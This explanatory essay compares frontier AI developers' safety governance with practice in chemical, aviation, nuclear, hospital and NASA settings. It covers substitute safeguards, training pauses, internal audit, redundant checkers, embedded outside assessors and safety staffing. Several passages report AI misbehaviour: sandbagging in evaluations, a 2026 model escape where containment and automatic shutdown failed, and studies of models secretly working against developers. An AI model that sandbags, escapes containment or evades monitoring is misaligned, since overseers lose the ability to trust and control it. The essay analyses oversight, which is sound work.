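Chemical companies have rules for when one safeguard can temporarily stand in for another. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override* quotes IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic systems that bring a plant to a safe state, which lets a plant keep running with part of such a system switched off only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. Someone must authorise and log each bypass, and operators must know how long it may last. Alarms and the manual shutdown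 should keep working throughout. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* adds that if a bypass lasts many hours, staff should check that conditions haven't changed and that the compensating measures are still valid.

A developer could apply the same rules to a test of dangerous capabilities. It could switch off the classifiers that block attacks, but keep the monitors and the stop switch working and set an end date. OpenAI's July test had no chain-of-thought monitoring, so it wouldn't have met the rule about alarms.

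Even with both layers working, 0.1 harmful events a year might be far too many. Kenexis' example target for accidents that kill several people is one per million years. If each boundary crossing could do that much damage, the company would need seven independent layers of this strength and would have trouble finding seven that don't share a weakness.

### What AI developers allow

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a clause much like the payment-card rule. It applied if a model needed the company's stricter "ASL-3" protections and Anthropic couldn't provide them immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could then approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" but were faster or simpler to put in place. To prevent misuse, for instance, Anthropic might block some answers or have a weaker model handle a risky subject. To prevent theft, it might keep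 the model's weights on an isolated network used for nothing else.

The two officers would share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which standard it couldn't meet. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Anthropic expected to need such steps only rarely. The clause included no test for equivalence and no role for an outside assessor, so the two officers would decide what counted as "the same level of assurance".

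By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, it promises to keep its measures at least as robust as they are now, though the details may change. This resembles the customised approach in the PCI Security Standards Council's rules for payment-card security, in which a company meets a requirement's objective in its own way. The assessor must devise tests for each customised control, and a company that uses this approach can't also use a compensating control. The council recommends the approach only for organisations with robust risk management.

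Anthropic reports noteworthy changes to its safeguards in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months. It says it should try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but doesn't say the same of temporary ones. Chemical plants are rightly stricter about temporary changes, since turning off a safeguard for a two-week test can do more harm than weakening it slightly for a year.

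OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its appendix of safeguards is only illustrative. OpenAI could therefore substitute one safeguard for another, subject to the usual review by the Safety Advisory Group and senior leadership. Substitution is harder for a Critical model, because there is no standard for a substitute to meet until OpenAI specifies what adequate protection would be.

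According to METR, Google DeepMind's framework has conditions for halting both deployment and development. The framework's security levels are only recommendations, so using a different measure doesn't necessarily require a formal exception.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The tiers are based on capabilities but can also include estimates of risk. An estimate of risk would make it easier to compare a substitute with the original safeguard, while a capability tier shows only that the model needs protection. California's SB 53 makes large developers comply with the frameworks they publish under it, so what such a framework allows as a substitute could have legal consequences. (Anthropic handles its SB 53 obligations in a separate document.)

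| Rules | What the substitute must achieve | Who approves it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | A similar level of defence | An assessor who didn't design it | Worksheet and tests, reviewed yearly |
| IEC 61511 | Adequate risk reduction during the bypass | Someone with authority over bypasses | Hazard analysis |
| Anthropic, 2025 | The same level of assurance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No set test |
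| Anthropic, 2026 | Equal or greater robustness | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Report |
| OpenAI | Sufficiently low risk | Senior leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Capability and safeguards reports |

The AI developers' standards sound about as demanding as the others. The main difference is that the company seeking the exception also decides whether the substitute is good enough.

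### Which substitutions work

A cautious assumption can replace a missing test result. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. OpenAI has a similar rule for "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse in tests than it could. If evaluators can't overcome the sandbagging, OpenAI can use a conservative upper estimate of the model's real ability. The developer then protects some models more than they need, but it doesn't have to rely on missing evidence. The approach works only for dangers that someone has thought of.

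Monitoring can also cover some gaps in evaluation. A monitor may catch a model doing something that did not show up in testing, as happened with OpenAI's long-horizon model. How well this works depends on how quickly the harm happens and whether anyone can undo it. If an agent starts deleting files, staff can stop it and restore the files from a backup. But if a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, that person still has them after the developer bans the account an hour later. A classifier that blocks the answer before the user sees it is a better substitute in that case.

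A monitor's alarm may interrupt the copying of a model's weights, and deleting the weights may prevent a future theft, but neither helps once a thief has a complete copy. A developer without strong protection against theft therefore needs another barrier that works before the copying finishes. Anthropic's isolated network is a good example because it serves the same purpose as the missing protection. But isolation also makes a model harder to use, which is probably why companies don't isolate all their models.

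A policy can't replace a technical barrier either. Kenexis tells analysts not to count training as a layer of protection. A rule against copying weights may make honest employees more careful, but it won't stop an employee who intends to steal the weights.

Instructions to AI models are a harder case, because they can have a large effect. In the worked case, a hundredfold drop in attempts, like the one OpenAI found with its products' instructions and software, would more than make up for losing a layer that fails one time in ten. But a barrier is meant to stop a model that ignores its instructions, and instructions do nothing against that model. A developer should count them as a way to reduce attempts and still keep the barrier.

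Vetting users has a similar weakness. Anthropic's 2025 policy let trusted users use a model with reduced safeguards if other controls gave equivalent assurance. Vetting alone might meet that standard for an honest research group, but not if someone steals the group's password. Anthropic suggested combining vetting with secure access, monitoring, logs and an incident response plan, which seems right.

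### Slowing down

If no substitute is good enough, a developer can stop or delay the work. In LOPA terms, this lowers the number of triggering events. A model that isn't running can't try to escape, so the developer doesn't need to know which safeguard is weak. A pause is therefore the most general substitute, but it doesn't protect existing weights or stop people from misusing models already on the market.

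OpenAI used several kinds of pause in the summer of 2026. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped all frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet from its research clusters. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to look for gaps. On August 18, OpenAI reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

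This was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said the security work had caused great cost and delay. Forlini noted that outsiders couldn't yet judge whether the new protections were adequate, because OpenAI hadn't published a full account of the attack. Evidence from the later escape on September 20 was mixed, since the monitoring worked but the containment and the automatic shutdown didn't.

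In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable.

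*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly one day for every two to three weeks of delay. That gives governments and other companies almost no extra time to prepare. But Anthropic's engineers still get six weeks to improve security before training starts on a model that might be worth more to a thief or better at escaping.

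The arithmetic also suggests that stopping work does little by itself. In the worked case, a two-week pause avoids about 0.4 boundary-crossing attempts. That prevents about 0.04 harmful events if one layer is missing and about 0.004 if both are working. If the company uses the two weeks to add a third independent layer that also fails one time in ten, the rate of harmful events falls from 0.1 a year to 0.01 for as long as the layer keeps working. That reduction is a benefit of the pause only if the company wouldn't have added the layer otherwise. The pause may well help, since a shared service is hard to replace while thousands of agents are using it, and researchers waiting to resume have a reason to help with the work.

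The main argument against pausing is Anthropic's worry that less careful competitors would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic adds that developers who stop would lose their ability to do safety research. It has therefore attached conditions to its commitments to delay. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It drops this commitment if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level of capability have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs.

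These conditions don't cover the case that worries people most, a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it hasn't promised to. GovAI thinks a company should be honest about its constraints instead of keeping commitments on paper that it won't follow, but worries that other developers will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

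The argument about competitors is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. A leading developer probably won't lose its position by pausing for two or six weeks, and both companies chose to slow down without waiting for their rivals. It might lose that position during a year-long pause, which would be easier to sustain if rivals paused too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate the pace of development.

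A pause can also interrupt safety work, because evaluators and alignment researchers need to run the same models. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first.

The decision to restart matters as much as the decision to stop. Anthropic's pause on releases lasts until its filters improve, while its training delay has a target month. The delay is "at least" six weeks, so Anthropic can extend it, but if the security work isn't finished by January, someone there will have to argue for more time against a schedule based on the work being done.

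## Who checks whom, and when extra checkers help

Anyone at Anthropic who wants to extend the training delay past January is more likely to succeed if the person they need to persuade isn't also responsible for the training schedule. Banks face a similar problem with traders and lending targets, and they have a standard way to separate the people who take risks from the people who check them.

### The three-lines model

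In the three-lines model, the first line is everyone who does the work and is first responsible for its risks. Specialists in areas such as risk and compliance form the second line, which advises the first and challenges its decisions. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the other two are doing their jobs. It reports to the board of directors, so the executives it examines can't easily suppress its findings.

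*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) applies the model to AI developers, with the research and product teams and their managers as the first line. Schuett expects that assigning risks to particular people would reveal risks that nobody covers. The open network connection in Anthropic's hacking tests was a gap of this kind. Internal audit would also give directors a source of information other than the executives they oversee.

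The three lines provide less redundancy than they appear to, because second-line staff rely largely on what the first line tells them, and auditors usually look at a sample of past work. Many large banks had three lines before the 2008 financial crisis, so the structure alone guarantees little.

AI developers may also find it hard to keep the lines of defense separate, because the people who understand a model well enough to challenge its builders often helped build it. An alignment researcher may train a model to behave well and then test whether it does.

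### What internal auditors would do

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe the practical details in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. A chief audit executive proposes a plan, the board approves it, and the auditors examine the areas it covers according to risk. They can audit the models, the systems around them, or how the company makes decisions.

Auditing a model is most direct, but it needs scarce specialists and holds up releases, and its results go out of date quickly as people find new jailbreaks. Auditing systems means checking whether the logs record the right things, whether alerts lead to action and whether staff can contain an incident. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this. Auditing governance is cheapest, and the results stay valid longest, but auditors who read only policies can miss what happens in practice. Equifax, a credit-reporting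 company that hackers broke into in 2017, had documented risk registers and incident policies but still left known flaws unpatched.

At the end of 2025, outside checks of AI developers mostly covered models and security certificates, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was auditing how the companies made decisions. That gap matters because OpenAI's missed alerts were mostly a failure of decision-making. An auditor who traced one old alert from the detector to the person who could stop the run might have found the problem without knowing much about hacking.

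Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, so a weakness that appears just after an annual audit could affect three releases before the next one. They suggest auditing the riskiest areas every three to six months after a serious incident, and using quick reviews for unexpected issues. Even a quick review takes six to eight weeks, so internal audit is too slow to stop a dangerous run, but it can check that someone else can stop one.

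A company also has to choose who does the auditing. Employees know the systems and can review confidential information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may understand the technology less well or want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is a permanent head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They also repeat Schuett's concern that real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

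Internal audit is standard at listed companies, and Anthropic was planning in November to go public, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But internal auditors often concentrate on accounts and legal compliance, so a listing won't by itself lead anyone to test whether a shutdown switch works.

### Who decides at the three leading developers

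Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, senior leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, so this second line depends on the people it advises. The Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. Under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee can also halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.

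The same terms are meant to keep profit out of these decisions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, explains that on safety and security issues, which include everything the committee decides, the company's directors may consider only its charitable mission.

This committee comes closer than any other body at the three developers to having the authority to stop work without being responsible for a schedule. But its agreed power to halt covers releases, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. The committee also has to learn of a problem in time to act. A later report by the campaign group, Not For Private Gain (2026), says there are early signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising the oversight the agreements intended and may lack the staff and access to do so, though it adds that much of the relevant information isn't public.

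When OpenAI makes a material change to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document it wrote for Californian and European law, it presents the change to the committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". It publishes its reasons for the change within 30 days. The document doesn't mention a veto for either body.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. In October 2024, the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Someone with both jobs knows the research very well but has a stake in its progress, so the three-lines model would separate the two jobs.

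Google DeepMind's arrangements are the hardest to judge from outside. The February 2025 version of Google's framework named three councils that might approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. The current version uses the phrase "the appropriate governance function", which could mean any of them. Outsiders can't tell from the framework who could stop a release, though Google may well have clear internal rules.

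| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Senior leadership | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Staff who prepare the evidence | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, informed afterwards |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | "The appropriate governance function" | Not specified |

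### How an extra checker can make things worse

Adding more checkers may not strengthen these arrangements, even though it is the obvious way to try. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people likewise wanted more guards at nuclear plants. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, by the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), gave three reasons why extra guards might make a plant less safe.

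Sagan's first reason is common-mode failure, in which an added safeguard causes a failure that the others can't stop. For example, a new guard could be working for the thieves. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

AI companies worry about outside assessors for a similar reason. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says they feared assessors would take proprietary information to rivals. Six more people would add less than half a percent to even the 1,300 staff that Anthropic had in 2025. But most employees don't have such wide access, and few expect to work inside a competitor a few months later.

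The second problem is that people relax when they know someone else is checking. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. As Snook describes in *Friendly Fire* (2000), the lead pilot identified the helicopters as hostile and asked the other pilot to confirm. The second pilot replied that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as agreement, and the second pilot assumed the lead had identified them properly. The crew of a radar plane, who were supposed to control the area, didn't intervene.

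If one reviewer working alone catches 80% of serious mistakes, two who work just as hard and fail independently catch 96%. If each relaxes and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, a gain of four percentage points that hardly justifies a second salary. If each catches less than about 55%, the pair catches fewer mistakes than the single reviewer did.

Sagan's third reason is that protection encourages risk-taking. Each joint in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets had a second O-ring behind the first. NASA kept flying after hot gas damaged the first ring on earlier missions, partly because managers trusted the second. Both rings failed on the cold morning of the accident in 1986.

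In the example with two reviewers, the share of mistakes that get through falls from 20% to 4%. But if leaders respond by approving more than five times as many dangerous projects, more mistakes get through than before. Such a response is plausible in AI. Reuters, in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, says AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. Anthropic's case is more mixed, because its chief executive called for both a slower pace and outside evaluation in the same essay.

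### Redundancy as proof

Sagan asked whether extra protection makes a plant safer, while Downer (2009), in *When Failure Is an Option*, asks whether it can show that something is safe. Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers calculate the failure rate from its redundant parts. This moves the uncertainty into the calculation's assumptions, including that the parts fail independently and that the mechanism for switching between them will work.

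The assumptions are sometimes wrong. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Java. The following year, mechanics left the same small seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet, and all three lost oil in flight. Both crews restarted at least one engine and landed.

Airliners are nevertheless extremely safe. In a later book, *Rational Accidents*, Downer credits this largely to decades of experience with designs that change slowly. AI developers don't have that experience, since each new model can do things that no earlier one could. To show that its review bodies would catch a mistake, a developer needs a record of the mistakes they have caught and missed, because a list of the bodies shows only how many chances there were to catch one.

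### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Sagan's concerns came out of a longer argument about whether good organisation can prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled if trouble spreads before people can step in. Extra safety devices can make a system more complex. Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

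A group at Berkeley studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Its paper *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes the flight decks of aircraft carriers. The navy is strictly hierarchical, but even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop flight operations without asking a superior, and has a duty to do so if something looks dangerous. Many people also watch each landing from different positions. In the researchers' view, such organisations escape Perrow's dilemma by following strict procedures most of the time and letting whoever sees the danger act in an emergency.

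Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which looks like high reliability, but Sagan found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The guard's alarm set off alarms at nearby bases. The alarm at a base in Wisconsin had faulty wiring and sounded the signal to launch. Pilots were starting down the runway in nuclear-armed jets when an officer drove out to stop them.

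Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had exaggerated the difference between the two theories. The dispute is hard to settle because a long record without disaster could reflect either good management or luck.

The accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 partly fits Perrow's theory. Nobody expected Artifactory to become an escape route. But people had weeks to step in, so the system wasn't tightly coupled, and the accident was avoidable by Perrow's definition.

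AI developers can't copy the way sailors on carriers practise the same landings thousands of times, because a developer's most capable model changes every few months. They can more easily copy the sailor's authority to stop work. This authority is valuable because any one of many people can halt work without the others' agreement, which avoids the voting problem that made extra evaluation teams useless in the earlier calculations. It also causes more false alarms, which a company has to tolerate if it wants people to keep speaking up.

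### Double-checking medicines

Some of the more direct evidence on second checkers comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient gets it. *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated three as good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Depending on the study, nurses did the second check for 52% to 97% of doses.

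*Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study in a children's hospital. Observers watched 298 nurses on nine wards give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records to find errors.

Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But 92.5% of the required checks were "primed", meaning the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, such as the dose they had calculated. Only 36 doses, or 1%, got an independent check. Among doses that required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses did one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so checking had no clear effect.

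Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for 26% of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses than for the ones they didn't double-check. People may pay more attention to a check they asked for, or nurses who had time to find a colleague may also have had time to prepare the dose carefully. An observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

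The study also can't show that required checks are useless. Only 231 of those doses lacked a complete double-check, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit, and 36 independent checks are far too few to judge that method. It does show that people can follow a two-checker rule almost perfectly while rarely checking independently. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

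These error rates don't apply to AI companies. A nurse compares a dose with a prescription in a few minutes, while someone reviewing a new model may spend weeks on a question that nobody can answer with certainty. Priming is probably a problem for model reviewers too, and it may be worse for them, since a long, well-written argument influences its reader more than a number spoken aloud.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads a Safeguards Report that already argues for a view of the risk. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR's earliest review of an Anthropic risk report relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions and much less on the underlying evidence. Reviewers could make such checks more independent with little extra effort by looking at the raw results and recording their own estimate before reading the company's conclusion.

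### What the *Columbia* investigators recommended

Even an independent checker can't help if the people in charge don't have to listen. In January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked three times for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain any. The shuttle broke up during reentry on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

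The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August. It found that engineers had been expected to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe. The shuttle programme was under pressure to meet a deadline for the International Space Station, and the same managers were responsible for schedule, cost and safety. Much of the safety staff's funding came from the programmes they were supposed to check.

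The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would control the technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA had received similar advice before. After the *Challenger* accident, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office, and NASA created one at its headquarters. But that office didn't control the safety staff at the space centres, who still depended on the programmes there. An independent office can therefore change little if it controls neither the money nor the exceptions.

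None of the AI developers' published arrangements is fully independent by the board's standard. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who decide whether a safeguard is good enough also run the business. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is not responsible for the schedule, but it oversees other people's technical judgements instead of controlling the requirements itself.

Separation also has drawbacks. Engineers who never work on the product can lose touch with it, and few people understand frontier models well enough to staff a second technical organisation. A company could start by separating the authority to grant exceptions, which needs only a few experienced people.

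### The outside assessors of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outsiders look more closely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But Reuters' sources said that in the negotiations that followed, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had become more open by October 8.

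On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

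OpenAI named its first four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and gave each a narrower task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

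| Assessor | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
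| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected evaluations | OpenAI can request redactions. Nothing on models that are only in internal use |

The biggest gap in access at OpenAI is probably informal conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

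These rules matter because the *Columbia* engineers shared their worries in emails and conversations long before any report included them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves both the individual assessors and the staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

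In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because it would cover the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

Funding is less of a problem for some assessors than it was at NASA. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment either. Unpaid assessors still depend on the company to invite them back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Goodfire's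 findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work.

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence that access hasn't made METR timid. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also found that the public report understated how much development was speeding up.

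Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment of how far AI was accelerating its research. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others move faster. That concern is reasonable, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. McCandlish also said this work was separate from the new embedded programme, under which Anthropic has promised narrower redactions, so the next reports will be a better test of the new terms.

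A company can also control what the public learns through the timing of publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes more sense for a security flaw that attackers could use than for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

Some of Sagan's concerns apply here. METR now works at both companies, so one blind spot in its methods could affect both. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed barring evaluators from working inside two of them at once. That would reduce the risk of leaks and might bring in assessors with different methods. But few groups have the expertise, and an assessor who has seen one company's mistakes is better at spotting them in another. Staff may also become less careful if they assume METR or Apollo would have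 noticed a problem, even though Apollo has six people for four months and METR's first task at OpenAI covers a single run.

As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. So most of the decisions that Gomez and colleagues found unaudited in 2025 are still outside the assessors' scope at OpenAI. METR may publish on Anthropic's practices as well as its risks, which makes METR's task closer to an audit.

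The published terms don't give any of these assessors the power to stop a training run or a release. Anthropic compares the assessors to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. Bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it is doing, while an assessor can only persuade the company or embarrass it later.

Transluce's agreement partly makes up for this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. People with no stake in the schedule can therefore report to a body that can halt a release. This would help more if every assessor could alert the committee during the work, since a final report may arrive after the model is already in use.

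## Staffing as a dependency of every other function

Outside assessors need help from people inside the company. OpenAI has promised Apollo access to researchers who can explain its models and records, according to the terms that thezvi quotes. The people who know a model well enough to explain it are probably often the same people who test it and investigate its alerts, so adding a layer of checking can leave them less time for the existing layers.

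Evaluation, security and governance each provide part of the protection, and all of them depend on staffing. A staff shortage therefore makes several functions more likely to fail at the same time, rather than appearing in a fault tree as one failed part.

### What a shortage does to backups

Suppose two safeguards rely on the same pool of engineers. Four weeks out of five, the pool is large enough and each safeguard fails 5% of the time. In the fifth week people are ill, on holiday or busy with a release, and each safeguard fails 30% of the time. Overall, each fails 10% of the time, so anyone who assumed independence would expect both to fail together 1% of the time. The real figure is

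0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.30² = 2%

and 90% of those joint failures happen in the short-staffed weeks.

Adding a third safeguard run by the same staff would lower the joint failure rate to 0.55%. Hiring enough people to make every week normal would instead lower it to 0.25%, with just the original two safeguards.

Whether failures happen together matters much less for functions in series. A two-step chain with these failure rates works 82% of the time, compared with 81% if the failures were independent. A staffing shortage hurts the chain only by making each step less reliable on average, but it also removes much of a backup's value.

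### More than headcount

A team can have enough people and still lack expertise, time, authority or continuity (keeping knowledge when shifts change, teams reorganise or people resign). At OpenAI, the people who handled the June alert about network scanning may have lacked expertise in alignment. The leaders who handled the July break-in lacked continuity, because they didn't know what their colleagues had found.

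Hiring fixes some of these shortages more easily than others. New staff eventually give everyone more time, but for the first few months they take time from the colleagues who train them. They add expertise only if they know something the existing staff don't. They don't add authority, because a team that can only recommend a halt can't order one, however many people it hires.

### What the published figures count

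The leading developers declined to tell a columnist how many people they had working on safety. The columnist then asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, for an estimate. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that in March 2026 Glass.ai counted 373 such people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, nearly a third.

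Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people doing safety-related work. It defined that work broadly, from aligning models with human values to keeping chatbots from triggering psychosis in users. It also looked at temporary fellows and at participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. But it could easily have missed someone whose public profile has little detail about their job. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low without offering their own, and Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams' work.

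Anthropic has a point, since an engineer who secures a training cluster may never use the word "safety" online. But even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true share would be under 7%. A headcount also can't measure how much time people in mixed teams have for safety work when a product is due.

An older figure for OpenAI is based on a much narrower definition. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, counted only staff working on "AGI safety", which means keeping a future AI with roughly human-level general abilities from causing a catastrophe. Fortune (2024) reported that, by his count, their number fell from about 30 to about 16 in 2024. This is one former employee's estimate, and it leaves out most of the people Glass.ai looked for, so comparing the two can't show whether OpenAI's safety staff has grown since.

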